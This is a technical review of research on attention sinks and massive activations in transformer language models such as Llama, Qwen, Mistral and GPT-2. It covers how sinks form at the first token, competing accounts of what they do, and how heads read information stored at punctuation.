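*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces how Llama and Qwen models turn the first token into a sink. In Llama 2 7B, the token's residual stream vector has an ordinary size until the feed-forward layer after the second attention layer adds extremely large values, known as massive activations, to a few of the vector's 4,096 coordinates. Later layers usually change these coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the large values remain until another feed-forward layer near the end of the model cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

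The feed-forward layer affects so few tokens because of the way it computes its output. It projects its input in two ways and multiplies the results. For the coordinates in question, both projections measure almost the same thing, namely how far the input **h** points in a particular direction **s**. The amount that the layer adds to coordinate *k* is therefore roughly a square:

output*ₖ* ≈ *λₖ* (**s** · **h**)²

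If one token's vector extends ten times as far in this direction as another's, it receives 100 times as much. The affected coordinates share the direction **s** but each has its own multiplier *λₖ*, so they grow together in nearly constant proportion.

Before the next attention layer computes queries, keys and values, the model normalises each vector. Llama models divide the vector by its length and multiply it by √*d*, where *d* is now the number of coordinates in the residual stream. This example uses invented values for three tokens, two of which have massive activations.

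| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Each of the other 4,094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A, after | 57.2 | 28.6 | 0.03 |
| B, before | 1,000 | 500 | 1 |
| B, after | 57.1 | 28.6 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary token, before and after | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Normalisation makes A and B almost identical, although the massive activations in A were twice as large. It also shrinks the other coordinates, which hold whatever distinguished the two words, almost to zero. In Llama 2 7B, the normalised vectors of tokens with massive activations had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another.

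Nearly identical vectors produce nearly identical keys, so each head has an almost fixed key for the sink. A head attends to the sink if its queries generally point closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens. In heads that don't attend to the sink, the queries are closer to the other keys, and attention depends more on what the tokens contain.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* that the sink's key had a cosine of about −0.55 with the keys of other tokens, so it pointed well away from them. Ordinary queries had a cosine of about 0.50 with the sink's key and −0.20 with other keys. The key's angle matters more here than its length. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama-3-8B is shorter than other keys, which alone would bring its scores closer to zero. Its value vector is also short, so the token contributes little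 to the attention output.

Rotary position encoding could turn distant queries away from the sink's key. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that about 75% of the positive part of the sink's score came from two coordinates, usually in a pair that rotates slowly. With typical settings, such a pair turns by about 21 degrees over 1,000 tokens, which lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.93, so a token far into the text can still match the sink's key.

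In one experiment, replacing the sink's normalised vector with an average computed in advance did not reduce the model's performance. This directly tests the claim that the vector is nearly constant, and the result means that later layers do not need information about the particular word at that position.

### How a model recognises the first position

Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models and found that 98.4% to 99.9% did so in the first position, but rarely elsewhere. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training.

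In models with rotary encoding, which depends only on the distance between tokens, the causal mask marks the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so at that position every head outputs the token's own value vector, multiplied by the output matrix. At later positions, a head outputs a mixture of value vectors from different tokens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, argue that feed-forward layers detect this difference and amplify it within the first two layers of the model.

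Mixing makes vectors shorter because their differences partly cancel. To estimate by how much, Peng and colleagues assumed that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine *a* with some common direction, and otherwise point in random directions. If a head gives them weights *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the expected squared length of the mixture is

*a*² + (1 − *a*²)(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

The first position has a single weight of 1, so the squared length there is 1. With *a* = 0.5 and four equal weights, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44, so the length is about 0.66.

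The measured differences are smaller. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output of attention had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first two positions had almost the same length (1.04 and 1.03). Length alone seems too weak a signal for models to identify the first token so reliably. The output's direction probably matters too, since the first position always undergoes the same transformation. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports a related difference, with the coordinates varying much less after the first position.

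Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the explanation on texts without a BOS token by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token does. The table gives the share of heads that then had a sink at the 16th token, using the measure by Gu and colleagues.

| Model | Normal attention | 16th token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
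| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The token also developed massive activations. By contrast, rotating the first token's key as if it were at a random later position hardly affected the sink in four of the models and made Mistral's weak sink somewhat stronger.

A further experiment separated the effect of a token attending to itself from the effect of not mixing different value vectors. When a text consists of one repeated token, heads can spread their attention over many positions and still output a single value vector, because all the copies have the same one. In Llama-3.2-3B, every copy developed massive activations. When Kiya and colleagues inserted a different token, the copies before it kept their massive activations and those after it did not. Massive activations therefore depend on the absence of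 mixing, at least in the three models where this worked consistently. The effect was weaker in Pythia and Mistral, and depended more on the choice of tokens.

Mistral's attention sinks depend mainly on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Peng and colleagues found that removing this token lowered the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B the share fell only from 94% to 89%, and from the third layer onwards it hardly changed. Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the 16th token. In Mistral, 64% of heads then had a sink at the 16th position and only 17% at the first. Llama-2-7B had sinks at both positions (76% and 92%), so either the BOS token or the first position can produce a sink in that model. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to training with a limited attention window, which the first token soon leaves, but they did not train a model to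 test this.

Full stops and newlines may become sinks in much the same way as the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that normalisation leaves them with unusually large vectors, which makes them attend mostly to themselves in early layers and so mix in little information from other tokens. This fits Oskin's finding that the first newline is a sink in Mistral-7B, but it isn't obvious why later newlines in that model behave like ordinary tokens.

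### GPT-2 uses a different mechanism

GPT-2 does not need the causal mask to find the first position, because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the version with 124 million parameters. Its heads also add a learned constant **b**, called a bias, to every query. If *q*ᵢ is the rest of the query, the attention score is

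score(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ + **b** · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

The second term adds the same amount to position *j*'s attention score for every attending token *i*, and this amount is much larger for the first position than for any other. It is larger because the first feed-forward layer gives the first position's vector massive values in three coordinates, which the key matrices then map to a direction close to **b**.

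Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of this process at a time. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position, excluding the first three layers and the last layer.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position's vector replaced with the second's | 0.017 |
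| Position signals of the first two positions swapped after the feed-forward layer | 0.035 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| Key weights for the three massive coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

Attention to the first token requires the signal for its position, but it makes almost no difference which token it is. Nearly half of this attention remains without the query biases, and about two thirds remains without the key weights for the three coordinates, so something else must also contribute.

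The position vectors also explain why GPT2-XL still had sinks when the text was a single token repeated. Each copy had a different position vector, so only the first copy looked like a first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without query biases, without position encoding or without feed-forward layers all form sinks too. None of these parts is necessary for a sink, and a change that weakens the sink in one model may have no effect in another.

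### Sinks without massive activations

Researchers have linked sinks to unusually large vectors since at least 2024. According to Gu and colleagues, Cancedda attributed the attention that the first token receives to the large size of its residual stream vector. Cancedda also studied the directions that models use. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) describes this method as sorting the main directions of the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns final vectors into predictions.

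But sinks can form without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. The next table compares ways of normalising vectors. Its percentages count sinks anywhere in the first half of a text.

| Normalisation | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each layer, as in Llama | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
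| Before and after each layer | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, but in attention layers the first step applies only to queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

The last design treats each coordinate separately, so it cannot turn massive activations into a nearly constant vector, yet it produced the most sinks. Common models therefore form sinks by turning massive activations into a fixed key, but a model whose design prevents this can form them in other ways.

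The number of coordinates in each head had a larger effect. With 8 coordinates per head, 4.1% of heads had a sink, compared with 46.0% with 128. The researchers suggest that a head needs enough coordinates to keep the sink's key well separated from the other keys. The models with small heads also predicted text less well, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because among models with a similar perplexity (10.7 to 10.8), the share of heads with a sink ranged from about 10% to 74%, depending on the design and training.

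Yang and Song examined what happens just before a sink forms. They defined a sink as forming at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3. In some models this layer varies by prompt, so they could compare prompts at the same layer of the same model before a sink had formed. They described each prompt's internal vectors by their singular values, which show whether the differences between tokens are concentrated in a few directions or spread over many.

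Adding these values to attention information improved predictions of whether a sink would form in the next layer. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.857 to 0.913. In the strictest comparison, the signal was clearest for sinks that formed within the next two or three layers. Its strength varied across sets of prompts, so Yang and Song do not treat it as a general warning sign.

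In Qwen3, the attention sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, but massive activations appeared at layer 6 for all 50. Massive activations therefore cannot have caused the sink to form initially in the 10 early cases.

To test for a causal effect, Yang and Song changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention, and compared the result with random changes of the same size. Their changes weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In Qwen2.5, opposite changes produced a difference of only about 0.02 in the next layer's attention to the first token. The singular values do affect sinks, but they are far from fully explaining how sinks form.

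### When a model cannot repeat a word

The same mechanism can make some language models fail when asked to repeat one word many times. They start correctly, then drift into unrelated text. In one example, a Llama model went from repeating "poem" to writing a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to attention sinks.

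In Llama 2, many heads in the first layer give more attention to other tokens than to the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive vector. But a long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same vector, because a head that attends to other copies still receives the value vector of the same word. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the repetitions continue, the vector at the last copy approaches the one the word would have if it were the entire text. The share of attention that goes to any instruction before the run shrinks towards zero.

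The model therefore processes the later copies as if they were first tokens. A few neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward layer, give them massive activations, and later layers attend to them as they would to a sink. A heat map would show this as heavy attention to the word that the model is supposed to repeat, which a reader could mistake for concentration on the task.

Yona and colleagues tested this by setting the output of those neurons to zero. In Llama 3, two earlier Llama models and Mistral, the vectors shrank at both the BOS token and the repeated words. They then made a narrower change that let the neuron act normally at the first token but held it at its ordinary, inactive level everywhere else. In the examples they show, the altered model kept repeating the word.

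The change had little effect on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores moved by between −1.83 and +0.97 points in three models, although Mistral scored slightly lower on all five. The evidence that the neurons produce the large vectors is strong, but Yona and colleagues did not count how often their change restored correct repetition. Some words never became sinks in Llama 2 however often they appeared, and the first layer worked differently in the other models. It is also unclear why the model produces one unrelated passage rather than another once it stops following the task.

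## What is attention to the first token for?

Softmax makes each attention head's weights sum to one at every position, even where the head has nothing useful to add. The best-supported explanation of first-token sinks is that they let a head put its attention where it has little effect. Researchers have also proposed that sinks stop the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar, mark off parts of a text, or give the model a fixed point of reference. Some of these explanations are compatible. Others don't suit the first token, which can't attend to later text and so can't hold information about it.

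### Doing nothing

Suppose a head can attend to four tokens. The first is a sink with a score of 6. The other three are irrelevant to the current token and have scores of 1, 0 and 0.

| Attended token | Score | *e* to the score | Weight | Weight without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 6 | 403.4 | 98.8% | – |
| Second | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 58% |
| Third | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fourth | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 21% |

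If the sink's value vector is close to zero and the others have length 3, the length of the weighted sum is at most about 0.035, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without the sink, the three other weights sum to 1, so the head has to add a mixture of the irrelevant tokens' value vectors.

Value vectors could also cancel each other out, but a head that relied on this would need them to cancel in every text. A head that concentrates its attention on one token also has little left to cancel that token with. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that if a sink receives at least 1 − *ε* of the attention and the head's output is no longer than *δ*, then

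length of the sink's value vector ≤ (*δ* + *εV*) / (1 − *ε*)

where *V* is the length of the longest value vector. With the weights in the table, a *V* of 3 and an output no longer than 0.1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.14.

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the BOS token unless the previous token is an apostrophe. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the head's value vectors in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* and found that the BOS token had the shortest and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore seems to make a large change after an apostrophe and a very small one elsewhere.

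The sink's value vector may be useful even though it is short. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), it tends to point in the opposite direction to the value vectors of tokens that carry meaning. In the example above, the three irrelevant tokens contribute a vector of length 0.035 at most, and a sink vector of about that length in the opposite direction would cancel it. The researchers set the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and concluded that the sink normally suppresses the small contributions of weakly attended tokens. If they are right, a head comes closest to doing nothing when the sink's contribution cancels that of the other tokens, and this may happen before the sink has all the attention.

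### Tasks that require a sink

These examples show that a sink is a convenient way to do nothing, but they don't show that it is the only way. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a model needs a sink for one kind of task.

The task resembles that of the apostrophe head. Each text begins with a BOS token, and one later token is the trigger. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and the remaining coordinates contain random numbers (zeros for BOS). The model has to output zero at every position except the trigger, where it has to output the average of all the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger.

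The first theorem covers models with a single attention head in a single layer. For any small *ε* and *δ*, there is a level of error below which every such model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

weight(*i*, BOS) ≥ 1 − *ε* at every position *i* except the trigger.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. BOS can attend only to itself and has to output zero, so its value vector must be almost zero.
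2. Suppose ordinary tokens give a fixed share of their attention, say 10%, to ordinary tokens. Their outputs must still be almost zero. In very short texts there is nothing for a value vector to cancel against, so the value vectors of the attended tokens must be almost zero too.
3. Take two of these attended tokens that differ clearly in one random coordinate, and put each of them between BOS and a trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But neither token contributes anything noticeable, so the model can't produce this difference.

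The trigger's own value vector could still contribute different amounts in the two texts. Ran-Milo deals with this by choosing a coordinate in which the trigger's vector can't make up the difference.

The result is weaker for models with several layers. In at least one layer, at least one position other than the trigger must give nearly all its attention to BOS. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head gave BOS almost no attention, while others had strong sinks.

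Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and divides the result by the number of tokens after BOS. If the trigger gives each of these tokens a score of 1, the model outputs their average. At every other position, all scores can be zero, and so can the output. Softmax attention needs a sink for this task because its weights must sum to one. The first proof also applies to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive amount, provided that adding a token never increases the weight of another.

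The theorems don't show that sinks in real language models exist for this reason. The multi-layer result covers only models with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers or residual stream. In a real model, another component could remove an unwanted output, and an idle head's output only has to be harmless, not almost exactly zero. Ran-Milo does point to a parallel to the task in a real model, a head that Guo and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B, which attends to various tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

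### Sinks as biases

Gu and colleagues describe the first token as a kind of key bias. A key bias adds an extra key for heads to attend to, which is the same for every text and has no value vector attached. The simplest version adds one learned number *b* for each head to the softmax:

weight(*i*, *j*) = *e*^score(*i*, *j*) / (*e*^*b* + *e*^score(*i*, 1) + *e*^score(*i*, 2) + …)

With *b* = 6 and scores of 1, 0 and 0, the three tokens get the same tiny weights as in the table, and no token has to act as a sink.

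If first-token sinks are only a substitute for this term, adding it should make them disappear. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), which describes an attention design for long texts, reports a test of a learned sink like the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The learned sink took over much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. One possible reason is that *b* is the same for every attending token, while the score of the first token depends on the query. A head can therefore use the first token to switch itself off at some positions and not at others. The researchers left the learned sink out of their final design.

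Gu and colleagues also removed the requirement that weights sum to one. They used a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately:

weight(*i*, *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−score(*i*, *j*))

If every token has a score of −6, every weight is about 0.0025, so the head can ignore all of them. Gu and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters this way, and none developed sinks. This agrees with Ran-Milo's result for ReLU and extends it to models trained on ordinary text. It is also evidence against any theory that says language models need a sink however they compute attention, although much larger models might behave differently.

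### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit what they call over-mixing across the whole model. An attention head averages vectors from different positions, and if many layers do this, the vectors can become so similar that later layers can't tell the tokens apart.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to token *i* at the start affects the vector at position *j* at the end. Information can travel between the two by many paths, each moving from position to position through the layers. They proved that

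effect of *i* on *j* ≤ *C*^*L* × (sum over all paths of the product of the weights along the path)

where *L* is the number of layers and *C* limits how much any layer can magnify a change. The weights are totals over all the heads in a layer, with an added term for the residual stream. No path from a later word can pass through the first token, because the first token can't attend to that word. Attention to the first token therefore leaves less for the paths that spread a change. In a model with one head per layer, if each token gives the first token 80% of its attention, a path that moves twice between other positions has a product of at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it ignores how a change to a word also changes the attention weights.

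To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. Without the BOS token, these vectors changed much more, and heads spread their attention more evenly. In another test, they asked the model to sum longer and longer lists of numbers. The tokens' final vectors were more alike without BOS, and this effect grew with the length of the prompt.

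A model that depends on its BOS token may stop working properly when the token is missing. Barbero and colleagues observed this in small models trained with BOS always in first position. Without it, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900. If Gemma depends on BOS in a similar way, some of the extra spread may come from this damage rather than from the missing sink itself. Models trained without a fixed BOS token formed sinks at whatever token came first, in about 65% of heads.

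Barbero and colleagues also predict that longer texts and larger models should both produce more mixing and therefore more sinks, which can be tested without removing anything. They trained models with 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time formed practically no sinks. Sinks became more common with longer texts, up to a limit, while the models' losses stayed similar. This is stronger evidence for their account than the perturbation test, because heads presumably need a way to do nothing in short texts too. However, they trained these models on only 5 billion tokens, so sinks might still have appeared in short texts with more training.

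The next table shows the result for size. It gives the number of heads whose attention to the first token averages more than 80%.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The do-nothing account could explain this trend equally well. In a model with 16 times as many heads, each head can have a narrower function, and a head with a narrow function is not needed at most positions.

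Over-mixing can't be the only reason for attention sinks. Ran-Milo's one-layer models, which mix tokens only once, developed strong sinks on 16-token texts because the task required them to output zero.

### Tagging parts of a text

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes an active role for sinks, a mechanism it calls "catch, tag and release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, its value vector adds the same mark to each of them, and later layers use this mark to treat them as a group.

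They show how this could work with a model that averages only the numbers after a separator. Given 7, 3, separator, 4, 8, it should output 6. Each number *x* starts as the vector (*x*, −1) and the separator as (0, −*s*), where *s* is very large. Attention scores in the first layer are plain dot products, so for 4 and 8 the separator's score is *s*, far above any other, and they attend almost entirely to it. Adding its value vector, (0, *s*), turns them into (4, *s* − 1) and (8, *s* − 1). The large second coordinate tags them as coming after the separator. The 7 and the 3 come before the separator and can't attend to it, so they don't receive the tag. Scores in the second layer depend on the tag, so the last token attends equally to 4 and 8, and the head outputs their average.

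The theorem shows only that a model with one particular choice of weights can average numbers this way. Zhang and colleagues present it as a proof that averaging requires the mechanism, but it does not rule out other methods.

The evidence from a trained model is suggestive. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found two sinks in the same prompt. The head's outputs clustered according to which sink each token had attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. They also compared three methods of removing half the model's weights, one of which, OATS, preserved sinks that the others destroyed. All three versions performed about equally well on multiple-choice questions without examples in the prompt, but the OATS version increasingly outperformed the others as the researchers added examples. The methods differ in more than their effect on sinks, so the other two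 versions may not have done worse because they lost sinks.

Zhang and colleagues intend this explanation for sinks later in a text. They think the first token works as a bias or as a way for an attention head to do nothing. A separator can mark the tokens after it as different from those before it, but the first token can't divide the text this way because no tokens come before it.

### Broadcasting the same vector

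Fesser and colleagues looked for both idle and active sinks in vision transformers, which process an image as a series of small patches and have no causal mask. In the image model DINOv2-Giant, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting. The two kinds of sink look identical in an attention pattern but respond differently to interventions, as the next table shows.

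| Change to the model | Sink with a short value vector | Broadcasting sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use a sink's value vector from another image | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

The first column of results fits the do-nothing account. Zeroing a vector that is already near zero changes little, but removing attention to it forces the head to attend elsewhere. The broadcasting sinks do contribute something, but a value vector from a different image works almost as well, so most of what they add isn't specific to the image. It works more like a fixed correction that the head makes at many positions.

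Fesser and colleagues did not test language models. If the BOS token in a language model broadcasts anything, it must be a fixed vector of this kind, because the text after the token cannot influence it.

### A fixed point of reference

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that sinks give a model a coordinate system. Attention scores depend on the angles between vectors, and in their view these angles are meaningful only if the model has stable reference points to compare tokens with. They classify Llama, Mistral and Gemma as having one reference point, usually the BOS token, and Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 as having several. In BERT, the reference point shifts from the beginning of the text in early layers to the end in later ones.

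Ruscio and colleagues' description of how this works in language models is hard to accept. In their example, "The cat chased the mouse", "mouse" attends to the BOS token and is related to "cat" through it. But the BOS token comes before "cat" and can't attend to it, so it can't pass on any information about "cat". The model could still compare both words with the same fixed vector, but this account would then need evidence that later layers use the comparison.

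They also attribute the first token's special role to rotary encoding, which leaves the first position unrotated. But rotary encoding affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so being unrotated gives a token no advantage by itself. Kiya and colleagues' experiment supports this, since changing the rotation of the first token's key hardly affected the sink in most models.

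Ruscio and colleagues distinguish the types using measures computed from the attention weights. For example, they treat tokens as points in a network and test whether the network is shaped like a star, with one token at the centre. Any strong sink produces a star, whether or not its value vector contributes anything useful. Su and colleagues list practical methods that use the sink as a reference point, for instance by treating tokens whose vectors are nearly at right angles to it as more informative. These methods show that engineers can use the sink this way, but the model itself may not. The sigmoid models without sinks are also hard to reconcile with the reference-point explanation, unless normalisation creates the need for a reference point, as Ruscio and colleagues suggest.

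### Can the first token hold a summary?

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) found that the first (BOS) token normally contains no summary of the prompt, although later tokens attend to it so much that it would be a good place to store one. In two Qwen models that process images and text, this token's vector was nearly the same for every input.

They then changed the causal mask in a single layer so that the BOS token could attend to the whole prompt. All other tokens kept their normal mask. After this change, the BOS token's vector identified which of 500 prompts it came from in up to 68% of cases in one model and 97% in the other, compared with 0.2% by chance.

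The models also scored higher on four text benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 56.2 with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 68.0 to 70.8. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the questions, which they left out of the final test. They did not study long, open-ended answers.

The change also weakened the sink. Attention to the BOS token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B, but by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The drop makes sense if sinks depend on a nearly fixed key, because a BOS vector that varies with the prompt produces a key that varies too. The better answers also fit poorly with a strong version of the over-mixing account, because information from the whole prompt could now reach every later token through BOS, and this extra mixing apparently did more good than harm.

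### Are heads with sinks idle?

If a head that attends to the first token does nothing, removing it should make no difference. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. It compared 12 rules for finding inactive heads. One picks the heads that give the first token the most attention. The others use the entropy of attention, the lengths of value vectors or the length of the head's output. Each measure has two versions, one that compares the head to others in the same layer and one that doesn't.

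For each text, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The table gives the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by the best other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
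| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The most reliable of the 12 rules, and the best for eight models, compared the average length of a head's output with that of other heads in its layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, most heads that looked inactive by other rules were not the ones that attended strongly to the first token. When each rule selected about a tenth of all heads, fewer than 19% of those chosen by any of the other rules were also among the heads with the most attention to the first token.

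The average makes the first-token rule look somewhat weaker than it is, because the rule does especially badly on the four OLMo models. On MMLU, only 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct gave the first token more than 7.7% of their attention, so the rule was mostly selecting heads without a real sink. Without the OLMo models, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%. The 12.2% is also slightly too high, because it uses whichever rule did best for each model on the same test.

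Even so, these shares are far smaller than the share of heads with first-token sinks, which Gu and colleagues found to be more than 90% in several models. Most of these heads can't be idle all the time, but the do-nothing account doesn't require them to be. The apostrophe head attends to the BOS token at nearly every position, so a rule based on average attention would classify it as inactive, yet removing it would remove its effect after apostrophes. The rule would also misclassify a head whose sink broadcasts information, since that head's output would not be close to zero. Small outputs from many heads could also add up.

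### What a reader can conclude from a sink

The do-nothing, key-bias and over-mixing accounts are compatible. A head can do nothing when a token's key attracts surplus attention and its value vector is short, and information mixes less when many heads do nothing. A head cannot both do nothing and broadcast at the same position, but both can occur in the same model. Tagging applies mainly to later sinks. The idea that the first token normally summarises the text conflicts with the causal mask, which stops that token from attending to later ones. The sigmoid models are evidence against the claim that every transformer needs a sink as a reference point.

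If a head gives the BOS token 99% of its attention at some position, it has probably moved very little information from the text to that position. This holds even if the BOS token's value vector is long, because the vector is almost the same for every text. A weight of 80% doesn't support the same conclusion, because small weights on the text can still matter. In Gema and colleagues' illustration, one head contributed strongly to the right answer with a weight of only 0.08 on the relevant words.

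A head that attends to a sink at one position may still be important at others. The positions where it stops attending to the sink are usually more informative about the head's function, as with the apostrophes in Gemma. To find out whether a sink contributes anything, researchers have to look at its value vector or replace it, as Fesser and colleagues did.

Leaving the sink out of a heat map and rescaling the other weights can be misleading. In this section's first example, doing so would raise the second token's weight from 0.7% to 58%, so a head that was adding almost nothing would appear to concentrate on a word.

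## What do heads read from punctuation and other words with little meaning?

A comma, a line break or an article can hold information about the text before it, unlike the first token, which cannot hold information about the text after it. An earlier head writes the information at that position, and a later head attends there to use it. Researchers have traced this process in a few cases and confirmed some of them with interventions. The evidence is weaker that language models generally rely on punctuation and function words to store context, and the results differ greatly between models.

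### How a line break can hold a sound

Suppose a line break has the vector *x* in the residual stream, and an earlier head adds a vector *w* that describes the preceding word. If *q* is the query of a later token and *W*ₖ is the key matrix of a later head, that head's score for the line break is (leaving out normalisation)

score = (*q* · *W*ₖ*x* + *q* · *W*ₖ*w*) / √*d*

The first term depends on the line break itself, and the second depends on what the earlier head wrote there. So two line breaks can get very different scores even though they are the same token.

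Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that detects rhymes using information stored at a line break. In one poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so this is not ordinary induction. When they split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, the largest came from pairing a feature at "gleam" for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature at the line break for a preceding "ee" sound.

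The head's OV circuit then copies the line break, which makes a new line more likely after "gleam". The head therefore helps to predict the end of the line rather than the rhyming word. A heat map would show only a word attending to a line break, and the explanation comes from breaking down the head's calculation. Replacing "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme would test this explanation more directly.

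### A country that doesn't fit

The head that attended from "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" was harder to understand. In a basketball example that gave an early clue, it attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. In a test on 185 lists of cities, it nearly always attended most from the country's name to the foreign city, which suggested that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together.

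The head doesn't need a feature for "foreign" to favour a foreign city, because it gives lower scores to cities that match the country. After subtracting the averages, Luger and colleagues found that a country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a cosine of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the relationship. Softmax then gives more attention to the foreign city. For example, if four matching cities each have a score of −2 and the foreign one has 0, the foreign city gets 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.135), or 65%, of the attention that the five share.

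In the Ivory Coast text, an earlier head attended to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote Zambian features at "a", and the later head responded to those features. The researchers tested the suppression rule on this text by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other names.

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
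| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit the suppression rule. But most other countries also attended to "a" much less than Ivory Coast did, so a mismatch with Zambia explains only part of the original weight. The roles are also reversed from the lists of cities, where the country attended to the item that didn't fit. Here, the country that doesn't fit attends to "a".

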